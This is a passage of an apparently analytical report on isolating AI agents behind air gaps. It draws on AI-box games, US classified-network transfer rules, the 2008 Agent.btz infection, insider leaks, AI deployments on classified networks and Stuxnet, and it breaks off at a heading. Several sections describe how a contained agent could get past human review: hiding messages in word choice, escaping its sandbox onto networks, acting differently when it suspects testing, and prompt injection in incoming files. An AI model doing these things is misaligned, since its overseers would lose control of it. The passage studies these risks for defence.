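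Yudkowsky then suggested rules for future games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and the AI player may not offer real money. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Accepting a complicated blueprint from the AI, or giving it limited internet access, doesn't count as a release, although either could end a real system's isolation. The game therefore tests only whether the AI player can persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI. It doesn't test for the harm that could follow when people act on useful answers.

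Both players also agree to reveal nothing but the result. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read the conversation would say the argument would not have worked on them. The secrecy prevents anyone from studying why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether an ordinary precaution such as a second gatekeeper would have stopped them.

In a mailing-list message that July, Yudkowsky said he wanted to refute people who could not imagine anything an AI might say to persuade them. One release is enough to show that such a person can be wrong, but not how often people would give in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

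Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who released him later wrote that he had taken part out of interest in the methods and had tried to be indifferent to the money. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists 26 more trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. It reports that both men got out in many trials but not all, and gives no count for Corwin. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes one game that Tuxedage played as gatekeeper and one as the AI, so if those are the two wins, only one was an escape.

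All of these players were human, so the results probably underestimate what a much more persuasive AI could do. But a gatekeeper in a game risks little more than money, while a real one might risk a career or a disaster. The games are also weak evidence about narrow output, because the AI player could write freely. Someone who typed 20 words a minute for two hours would send 2,400 words. At 10 bits a word, that is as much information as 2,400 choices from a list of 1,024.

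### Which of an agent's tasks would fit

An agent that may output only its final choice could still do varied work inside the air gap, such as writing thousands of lines of code, running tests and searching a stored library.

Sorting and selecting tasks fit best because they need little output. Assigning a receipt to one of 16 expense categories takes 4 bits, so 100 receipts take 400 bits. Copying out an amount below $1,000 takes about 17 bits, and a clerk can check it against the receipt. Ranking ten job applicants takes about 22 bits, but the ranking is much harder to check, and a biased one could do real harm. Many of the research questions in BrowseComp would nearly fit too, since their answers are short. The agent would still need a large library to find those answers, because limiting the output does not reduce the input a task requires.

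Short answers help with only some programming tasks. Suppose a fault lies in one of 1,024 files, and a programmer would need three hours to find it and one hour to repair it. An isolated agent could save three of those four hours by naming the right file, which takes 10 bits. If the organisation wants a new program, the agent could help choose the best of several finished versions, but someone outside would first have to write them.

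## How classified networks keep data apart and still move it

The United States armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their secrets on networks separate from the internet, so the government has to decide every day what may enter or leave those networks. Its public rules describe how staff carry data in and out. The networks have also had a serious malware infection from outside and several large leaks.

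### Separate networks, rooms and drives

American officials classify information by the damage a leak could do to national security. A leak of "Secret" information could cause serious damage, and a leak of "Top Secret" information could cause exceptionally grave damage. The Defense Department runs separate networks for different levels: NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for information up to Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret. These networks connect many sites around the world, so two people on different continents can exchange files over SIPRNet without using the public internet.

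Separation makes it harder to share information. *Cross-domain Transfer*, from the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, calls this problem "information isolation" and argues that classified information is useless if decision-makers can't see it.

The protection extends to the rooms where the computers are used. The fullest public account of how this works is the *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020), written for companies with classified contracts. It includes a procedure for using one computer for both classified and unclassified work at different times. Before classified work, staff clear the area of unauthorised people, put up a sign, fetch the classified drives from storage, inspect the computer's security seals and install the drives. Afterwards they lock the drives away, check the printers for classified pages and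 leave the computer switched off for 30 seconds. They record every change between classified and unclassified work.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal the data it is handling, and researchers have measured such signals in laboratories. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work to stop anyone outside a secure area from picking up these signals, mainly by shielding equipment and by keeping machines that handle classified data apart from those that don't. The shielded room described earlier addresses the same risk.

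Removable media, such as discs and USB drives, get the strictest everyday rules. According to STIG Viewer's June 2026 checklist, *Classified Reproduction*, every machine on SIPRNet must have writing to removable media switched off by default. A senior official must approve each person who may transfer data, and a security manager keeps the list of names. The only exception is for urgent, short-term operations where fixed facilities don't yet exist.

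These rules come from a 2010 order by US Cyber Command. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* shows that contractors at first had to stop all transfers from SIPRNet until the service approved new procedures. They also needed a letter from their government customer accepting the risk for each person who would write data, and a new letter whenever another employee needed permission.

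### Cross-domain solutions and data diodes

A cross-domain solution is an approved system that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. It differs from a firewall, which normally connects networks at the same level, according to Adam's (2024) Defense Department briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*. A cross-domain solution lets only a few services through, such as email or file transfer, and filters the content itself.

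The most common kind of cross-domain solution lets a person on a classified network operate a computer on a less sensitive one without transferring files. Keystrokes and mouse movements go to the less sensitive network, and a picture of the screen comes back. A second kind transfers files in one or both directions after removing malicious content and checking for secrets. A third kind stores data of several classifications together and shows users only what they are allowed to see.

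A data diode is a hardware link that lets data travel in only one direction. If it points into a classified network, staff can send in software and documents, but nothing can come back through it. The sender gets no confirmation over that link that a file arrived intact. Malware can still get in, although it can't use the diode to send anything out. A power plant can point a diode the other way, so that engineers outside can read its instruments but can't send commands through the link.

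Data crosses an air gap only by hand, so a network with an automatic cross-domain solution is not strictly air-gapped, though people often call SIPRNet air-gapped. Much of the government's experience is with tightly controlled connections, and it shows what an operator might gain by allowing such a connection.

Getting approval for such a connection is slow and involves several offices. An office within the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the testing programme and keeps a list of approved products. Under DoD (2015), a system that includes a cross-domain solution needs authorisation to operate, and a designated official must separately accept the risk to the whole department. After installation, staff test the system on site, patch it regularly and get it re-approved every year. A White House memorandum of January 2022 also ordered defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain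 solutions (Federal News Network, *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*), which suggests that the government did not have a complete list.

### A software update going in

The 2020 manual sets out how contractors move files by hand. DCSA is responsible for protecting classified material in an estimated 90% to 95% of US classified contracts, according to GAO, Congress's auditing arm. DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* now directs contractors to a newer guide, so some details may have changed.

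Every transfer needs a transfer officer, a person whose official title is "data transfer agent". DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) requires three signatures: the manager requests the appointment, the officer accepts responsibility, and a security official confirms that the officer knows the rules. The manager also promises to order transfers out of a classified environment "only when absolutely necessary".

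Suppose a classified system needs a security patch. The steps are roughly these:

1. An employee requests the patch. The officer logs the request along with the file's name, format, classification, source and destination.
2. On an unclassified computer, the officer downloads the patch to a disc and scans it for malware.
3. The officer takes the disc to the classified system and checks that the system can't write to it. If it can, staff must treat the disc as classified from then on.
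4. The officer scans the disc again on the classified system, preferably with a different company's scanner.
5. The officer copies the patch across. Whoever installs it records the change, the date and their own security clearance.

The scans are most useful against known malware. New malware, or a fault that the software's maker introduced, could pass both.

Most of these steps take about as long for one file as for fifty. Suppose, for illustration, that each trip takes two hours. Transferring fifty packages together would take two hours, while transferring them separately would take a hundred. This favours an agent whose operators can predict what it will need. An agent that discovers its missing packages one at a time, as programmers often do, would take far longer to supply.

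An automatic link removes some of this work. In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's networks, announced that it had been approved to use Amazon's cross-domain solution between its unclassified and classified software development services. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) calls the older method "cumbersome" because staff often had to burn CDs and carry them over. The announcement calls the new process faster but gives no times for either.

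### A document coming out

The rules for outgoing files are stricter, because a mistake can release a secret permanently. Two authorised people must be physically present throughout. For a slide presentation with no classified content, they would do the following:

1. They record why the mission requires the transfer, and take a new disc straight from its packaging.
2. They open the presentation in the program that created it and examine every slide, including headers, notes and anything hidden behind another object. Someone who knows the subject checks that nothing classified remains.
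3. They save the slides in an approved format. The manual allows only plain text, web pages and three kinds of image.
4. They review the converted files in full, since the manual forbids relying on random samples.
5. They copy the files to the disc, protect it against further writing, check that it holds only the intended files and compare these with the originals.
6. They label the disc and record what they released, who took part and the date.

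The reviewers also have to consider whether several files that are harmless on their own add up to something classified. The manual requires this check across all the files on one disc, which would not catch a secret spread over discs from different weeks. Separate answers from an oracle pose the same problem.

Programs generally can't leave a classified network in a form that a computer can run. Staff review the source code as text and then rebuild the program on the other side. The instructions for Unix systems make a narrow exception for compiled programs that official guidance says are unclassified. On those systems, reviewers must also assume that any data they can't read is classified. An operator who applied that rule to AI would never let model weights out, because nobody can tell by reading the weights whether they contain secrets.

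DCSA calls manual transfer "time consuming" and "labor intensive", and recommends automated review tools. It also permits a simpler alternative, in which staff print the material and a subject expert reviews the pages. Printing avoids the risks of electronic media, but someone may have to retype the contents.

### What the separation costs

The largest published cost figure covers the whole classification system. The federal government spent more than $18.3 billion on it in the 2017 fiscal year, and contractors spent another $1.5 billion, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). Federal spending had almost doubled since 2009. However, FAS (2010), a group that monitors government secrecy, pointed out that the 2009 total left out the CIA and the large Pentagon intelligence agencies. Comparing it with a later total that included them would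 exaggerate the growth.

Recent data are worse. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the office that oversees classification, warns that agencies' reported costs vary too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. For example, agencies reported spending the following on investigations for security clearances:

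| Fiscal year | Reported spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $714 million |
| 2023 | $300 million |
| 2024 | $983 million |

The office doesn't know whether the two sharp falls reflect real cuts or changes in accounting. Even a reliable total would measure what agencies spend on protecting secrets and leave out the usefulness lost when people did work late, badly or not at all because information was on the wrong network.

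Staffing figures are similarly incomplete. The office counts the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification and 649 inspecting their own agencies' programmes. Neither figure measures how many people move files between networks, and there appears to be no public count of transfer officers.

Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution, including development and testing, takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. He advises buying or modifying an existing product where possible, because that is usually cheaper and faster. The Army, for example, now has a policy for cross-domain transfer as a cloud service, as ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* describes. An AI developer with unusual requirements, such as filtering the output of thousands of agents, might still need a new product.

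The Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and the research institute RAND do not appear to have published an average time for approving a cross-domain connection or for getting ordinary commercial software onto a classified network. One reason may be that the process varies. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no standard, repeatable way of assessing the risk of a newer form of security for networks shared with allies and authorising its use. An operator of isolated agents could measure its own delays at little expense by logging when each request arrives as well as when staff complete it.

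### The 2008 infection

In October 2008, an NSA analyst noticed a signal from inside a classified military network. A malicious program was trying to contact its creator for instructions. The program had infected both SIPRNet and JWICS, according to interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011).

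The program, later called Agent.btz, had circulated on the internet for months and had reached the military computers of a NATO government that June. It copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive onto the next computer. This let it reach physically isolated computers, much as the Stuxnet malware later did in Iran.

Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), the first official account, that the infection began when someone inserted an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He later added that this person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the Defense Department's *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*. Nakashima's sources thought someone in Afghanistan, where the most infections occurred, had probably used a drive at an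 internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

The accounts also differ on who was responsible. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reported that some of the troops who fought the infection found this hard to substantiate. Shachtman described the program as a variant of a relatively harmless worm that was already three years old. A US government report in 2016 attributed Agent.btz to Russian intelligence services.

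The NSA's team found a partial remedy within a day. The program was sending requests for instructions, so they wrote a reply containing a shutdown command. They drove a server to another agency's office in a truck and tested the reply on it, and the program went dormant. But staff still had to take infected computers offline one by one, clean them and reformat their drives. New infections declined in early 2009, and the clean-up took nearly 14 months.

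In November 2008, the Pentagon banned USB drives throughout the department. The ban also covered digital cameras, handheld computers, printers and network hardware, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat images and share reports after operations. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the Pentagon lifted the ban in February 2010, but Nakashima described it as only partially lifted in late 2011. There appears to be no published estimate of the hours or missions the ban affected.

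The ban therefore removed a transfer method that the separation had made necessary. People who can't send a file over a network will look for another way to move it, and if the approved way is too slow, they may choose a more dangerous one. An operator who isolates agents should expect the same pressure from staff whose agents are waiting for files.

The separation may have stopped the program from sending secrets out. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", but officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that the program ever reached a controlling computer or delivered any secrets. Secrets may still have gotten out, since the drives that carried the infection in could also have carried documents out.

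### Leaks by people with access

Insiders, not malware, caused the best-known losses from these networks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material, hundreds of thousands of documents, including files copied from SIPRNet onto CDs. As emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* observes, this was another leak through removable media, even though the 2008 infection had supposedly led to stricter control of them. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, who worked on computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified material in an online chat group, including photographs of printed documents.

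All three had passed a background check and had permission to use the systems. Disabling disc writing would have hindered Manning, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a printed page in a bag. The Department of the Air Force (2025) requires random inspections, every three months, of people entering and leaving certain vaults and secure rooms. At that frequency, inspections are probably more useful for deterring leaks than for catching any particular one.

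### Applying the rules to AI agents

Several of these practices would work equally well for an isolated AI agent. Its operator can log every transfer, disable write access by default, and let programs out only as source code that someone has reviewed. In one respect, an agent is easier to contain than a person, because it can't leave the site with a printout or its memory of a document.

Vetting transfers less well to AI models because a clearance depends partly on a person's history and partly on the threat of prison, and neither has a clear equivalent for a model. An operator can test the model before deploying it, but the model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Vetting is imperfect for people too, since Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all passed it before leaking classified material.

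Requiring two people assumes that they won't both make the same mistake or both be dishonest. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second person because it is likely to share the first copy's faults. A different model would be better, and a person would be better still for important transfers, but human reviewers are slow.

Suppose an agent writes 200 pages a day and two people spend five minutes reviewing each page together. Reviewing one day's output takes them nearly 17 hours, or about 33 hours of staff time. If the organisation has only one pair of reviewers, who work eight hours a day, it can release at most 96 pages a day however fast the agent writes. A faster agent can still help by producing a shorter or better document.

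The human reviewers would also be looking for the wrong thing, because the instructions about hidden layers, old comments and speaker's notes are mainly designed to find secrets left in a file by accident. An agent could deliberately hide a message in the choice of words on an innocent-looking page, and converting the file to plain text would not remove it.

Malware scanners check incoming files for code that can harm a computer, so a plain text file normally passes. But the text could contain a prompt injection, instructions that an agent might follow when it reads the file. Even a picture of a web page can contain one if the agent can read the words in it. An operator therefore has to check incoming documents for their effect on the agent as well as on the machine.

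This limits what an agent could safely do with the most common kind of cross-domain solution, which shows the user a picture of a less sensitive computer. It would let an isolated agent look things up on the live web without transferring any files, and so recover some of the performance it loses on tests such as BrowseComp. But the agent's keystrokes would travel out to the less sensitive computer, and the system's designers had human typists in mind. At 40 words a minute, an agent that never stopped could type 57,600 words a day, about the length of a short novel. The operator could limit it to a few searches an hour, but even one search can reveal what a classified project is about.

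## AI models on US classified networks

Since 2024, American agencies have installed commercial AI models on classified networks like those described in the previous section. These are some of the closest examples of capable AI working without the internet. They give a rough idea of how long a model takes to reach such a network, what it lacks there and whether people find it useful. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies and officials responsible. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which the news site The Intercept sued to get.

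### What agencies have installed

In May 2024, Microsoft announced a service based on OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, which wanted help analysing the classified information they generate every day. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, described the cloud it runs on as "air-gapped" and isolated from the internet, according to Fortune (2024). According to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*, the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Intelligence officers rarely discuss their software publicly, so there is little public evidence of how well the service worked.

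The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, which announced in January 2025 that it would run OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By 28 August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network for three weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

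In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Agencies were already using the models, and only people who work in classified environments can get access. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the product as saying that it could run in top-secret environments. The military also used Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company, to turn large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

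The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has signed two rounds of agreements with AI companies. In the first, in July 2025, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received contracts worth up to $200 million each. The purpose was to develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon (2025), *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In the second, in May 2026, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to provide their technology on networks at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*).

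A company that has signed an agreement may not yet have a model in use. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department had approved all eight companies' AI for these networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether every company had full authorisation yet. The announcement named no models or hardware, so Google's role is especially unclear. According to the Miami Herald, an anonymous source told Reuters that week that Google had agreed to classified use of its models, but the announcement did not specify whether Gemini would run on disconnected hardware at a military site or in a larger classified cloud.

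Gemini's best-known military use is on GenAI.mil, a platform for sensitive but unclassified work that opened in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months. This shows strong demand for AI in the military, but it is not evidence about models behind an air gap.

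### One isolated machine, or a network of them

Venado has no connection to the wider internet. Scientists use it from their desktop computers, and its users include staff at Sandia in Albuquerque and Lawrence Livermore near San Francisco, so it is part of a private network that reaches several sites. It is unclear from public descriptions whether an automatic cross-domain solution connects that network to the outside, so Venado may not be strictly air-gapped. The military's secret and top-secret networks are larger than this one.

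An agent is more useful on a private network than on a single isolated machine, because it can use documents from every connected site without anyone carrying them over, and the model weights only have to be delivered once. But an agent that escaped its sandbox could reach far more computers, as the malware did in 2008. An operator worried mainly about the agent itself would do better to keep it on one machine or in one building and accept more manual transfers.

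The cost of hardware is another reason to share. Venado has 2,560 superchips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, plus 920 with ordinary processors only. A supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Vox reports that the average working life of one at Los Alamos has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. At a hypothetical price of $200 million, a machine that lasts four years costs $50 million a year before electricity and staff. An isolated operator pays this even when the machine is idle, because it can't rent the machine to other customers as a commercial cloud can.

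Some companies now offer to run this hardware for the government. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, and Leidos, a defence contractor, plan to put CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. This could spread the cost over several agencies, but the shared system would be larger.

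Los Alamos also keeps some especially sensitive nuclear data off its own users' network, on magnetic tapes that a robotic system fetches and reads. A model placed behind an air gap therefore doesn't automatically have access to everything else there.

### How far behind the models are

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, which gives the following delays:

| Model | Public release | Announced on an isolated or classified system | Delay |
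|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from Microsoft | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months |
| o3, on Venado | April 2025 | August 2025 | About 4 months |

There is no comparable figure for Claude Gov, because Anthropic built those models specially and announced them when agencies already had them.

Microsoft's 18 months of work must have started around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Much of the delay was therefore probably spent building the first platform of its kind, which a second model could also use. At Los Alamos, the weights arrived about a month after o3's release. The other three months included the move to the classified network, although accounts differ on when it happened. Vox dates it to August, after a period of open scientific work, while the laboratory said that month that it had happened "earlier this year". In the same announcement, the laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest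 reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before.

Newer AI suppliers say the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to a Reuters report that ARY News published as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. These times are for adding a new supplier, and a new version from an approved supplier might take more or less time.

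To speed up deployment, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office in a January 2026 memorandum to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. There appears to be no public record of how often it has met the target.

The delay at installation is only part of the lag, because an isolated site may also skip versions. Suppose a developer releases a model every *k* months and a connected user switches immediately. An isolated site installs a model *d* months after its release and keeps it for *u* months. On average, the site is behind the connected user by

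*d* + (*u* − *k*) / 2 months

If a new model is released every three months, a site that installs each version four months late is four months behind on average. If the site updates once a year, the average rises to 8.5 months. A site that met the 30-day target for every release would be about one month behind. Frequent updates can therefore matter more than a quick first installation. Each update needs new approval and another delivery of weights.

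Test scores give a rough idea of how much such a lag reduces performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's best score without tools rose by 4.1 percentage points between April and September 2026. Fable 5.1 gained the same amount from having web search and code execution, so being five months behind lowered the score on that test as much as losing both tools. On BrowseComp-style research, the lag would reduce performance much less than losing search would.

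### Missing tools, and tools that nobody has switched on

On Venado, o3 has no live web search, and the Los Alamos accounts don't describe it working as an agent. Its users type questions and read answers, much as people do with the public ChatGPT. These deployments therefore provide better evidence about isolated chatbots than about isolated agents.

An anonymous official said that work that took four hours on unclassified government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the official's reasons: other programs could not connect to GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents on it, and it could not work inside an email inbox.

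That is a twelvefold difference, but it doesn't measure how much an air gap reduces usefulness, because the official was describing features that the department had not provided on a platform that isn't air-gapped. An isolated network can have its own email, agents and connections between programs. The comparison is also one person's estimate, and the tasks were probably not identical, since much government work can't be taken home. It also conflicts with the department's statement that GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May 2026, unless the official and the department meant different things by "agents" or the official had different permissions from those users.

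Still, the complaint is relevant to isolated sites, because a recent model can arrive with few of the features that make it productive elsewhere. ChatGPT's military version started on GenAI.mil with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and the department said other features would follow. A site could meet the 30-day target for models and still be a year behind on tools. An operator should check which of the missing tools would work inside the air gap before blaming it for poor results.

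A lot of military work needs few tools. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper", where staff print briefing material, fill out rigid forms and format talking points. A model can do most of this with documents already on the network. These tasks resemble the 60 in the first section's example that needed nothing from outside.

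### Replacing a model after people depend on it

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to change models on a classified network. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products.

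On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses in operations, had moved months earlier. A federal district judge had ruled in late August that the designation was "illegal and baseless", but a second case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

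Removing Claude took more than six months, even though top officials had ordered it. Technicians had to detach it from each system separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews. According to Kahn, even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Reports of what users think of the change conflict. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. Michael, who represents one side of the dispute, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If nobody updated Claude after the department decided to remove it, those users may also have been comparing new models with an old one.

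An air-gapped site still depends on its supplier. Installed weights would keep working if the developer went out of business, but the site needs permission to use them and a source of newer ones. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind. Installing several models reduces that risk, but each needs approval and all must share the same limited hardware.

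### Organisations without an agreement

Few organisations can expect OpenAI to send them its model weights. A defence contractor may be able to rent a classified service instead, such as the one Amazon started in June (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). But a hospital or small research institute that wants its own air-gapped agent will normally have to run an open-weight model. The usefulness cost of isolation then includes the gap in capability between that model and the best closed one.

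On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, DeepSeek's open-weight model from August 2026 scored 18 percentage points, or 30%, below Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is more than four times as large as the drop in Fable 5.1's own score when it worked without tools.

The gap is harder to express in months. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was available by June, so DeepSeek reached that level at least two months after OpenAI. It scored 14 points below Anthropic's best model in April, so it was more than four months behind Anthropic. These figures come from one test, which each developer ran in its own way.

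An older comparison is closer to how an isolated agent would work. In the August 2025 test with a fixed library of documents, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B answered 61% as many questions correctly as GPT-5 when both used the better search method. The two models came out within days of each other, so age doesn't explain the gap.

The loss to an organisation depends on how much of its work is that difficult. In the first section's example, an isolated agent with 20 tasks staged produced 80 units of value, 20 fewer than a connected one. If an open-weight model did the 60 self-contained tasks equally well but produced only 61% as much value on the 20 staged ones, output would fall to about 72 units and the loss would rise from 20 to 28. If all 80 tasks were as hard as the research questions, output would fall to 49.

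The gap can be wider for some American organisations, which will be unable or unwilling to use DeepSeek's models because the company is Chinese. But an organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely and retrain it on private data. The Defense Department sees some value in this, and Michael described open-source models as a new effort there and a second path alongside proprietary ones.

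### Work that only an isolated model may do

The calculations so far assume that a connected agent is allowed to do every task. At a weapons laboratory, nobody may put nuclear weapons data on a machine connected to the internet, so a connected agent is useless for tasks that require that data, however capable it is.

Let *s* be the value of the work that only an isolated agent may do. The usefulness cost in the earlier example becomes

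25(1 − *q*) + 15*v* − *s*

With 20 of the 25 tasks staged and live tasks worth one unit each, the net loss of usefulness from isolation is 20 − *s*, where *s* is the value of the restricted work. If *s* is more than 20, the isolated agent is more useful overall. An organisation that works only with public information has an *s* of zero and gains nothing from isolation.

Venado is a good case for checking whether *s* can be large. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992, and the results are now valuable for checking ageing weapons without new explosions. Los Alamos planned to use Venado to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, also suggested using it to look for safer explosives and cheaper ways to manufacture components. No ordinary online service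 could have worked with the classified data behind these projects.

The evidence that o3 has helped is weaker. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". But Vox reports that people first used the system for general science, so some of that demand may predate the move to the classified network. Demand also doesn't show that the answers were good. A commenter on a LessWrong post by van der Weij about the article hoped that people had used o3 only for work they could verify, because it tends to bluff.

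Grider also described making a virtual weapon defective and blowing it up a thousand different ways. A supercomputer can run such physical simulations without a language model, so only the improvement that o3 adds should count towards *s*. The laboratory has published no figure for that improvement. But simulation might help users catch o3's mistakes, since they could test some of its suggestions without leaving the network.

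The move disrupted research outside the weapons programme. In its first year, Venado had supported work on materials, disease and the electricity grid, and scientists on a number of continuing projects lost access when it moved to a secure network. The laboratory had always planned the move. Vox gives this loss of access as a major reason for two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. In spring 2026 the laboratory expected both that summer. In mid-July, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as machines that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build.

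Isolating Venado therefore raised the total value of its work only if the weapons scientists gained more than the others lost, and nobody has published that comparison. The laboratory could keep both kinds of work by using separate machines, but it would have to pay for the second one.

Secrecy rules inside a classified network also limit the gain. Analysts are allowed to see only the secrets they need for their work, and Fortune (2026) warns that this separation could break down if every analyst's AI assistant knew all of an agency's secrets. An agency can partly prevent this by limiting each agent to the files its user may open, but the agent then can't find connections that depend on other files. Training a model on all the secret files would be riskier, because the agency could not easily control which secrets the model revealed to whom.

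## Malware that reached isolated computers

The 2008 infection of American classified networks was one of many cases in which attackers got malware onto computers with no internet connection, or built malware to do so. Most of the public evidence comes from security companies, which often found the malware years later and had to work out how it had spread. When they could trace how it reached the isolated computers, it was nearly always by USB drive.

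### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the network that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection. The plant used thousands of these machines, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form needed for reactors and bombs. Journalists and former officials attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither government has admitted responsibility.

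Most analysts think Stuxnet entered Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on a USB drive. Symantec, an American security company, traced the known infections to five organisations with operations in Iran. These were apparently industrial suppliers, whose engineers could have unknowingly carried the malware into the plant. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped get an earlier version inside. Both accounts may be right, because the attackers used several versions.

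Once inside, Stuxnet attacked only equipment that matched the machinery at Natanz. It varied the centrifuges' speed enough to damage them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there.

Stuxnet needed no live connection because its developers had built every instruction for the sabotage into the program, which required them to know the plant's layout in advance. The malware may have helped them learn it, since it also collected information about Siemens engineering projects on infected computers, according to a SecurityWeek report on research by ESET, a Slovak security company. A data diode that let files into the plant and nothing out would not have prevented the damage, because the sabotage did not require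 any data to leave the plant.

The program also spread far beyond its target, which led to its discovery. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010 while examining a customer's computer in Iran. By September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran.

### ESET's review of 17 malware families

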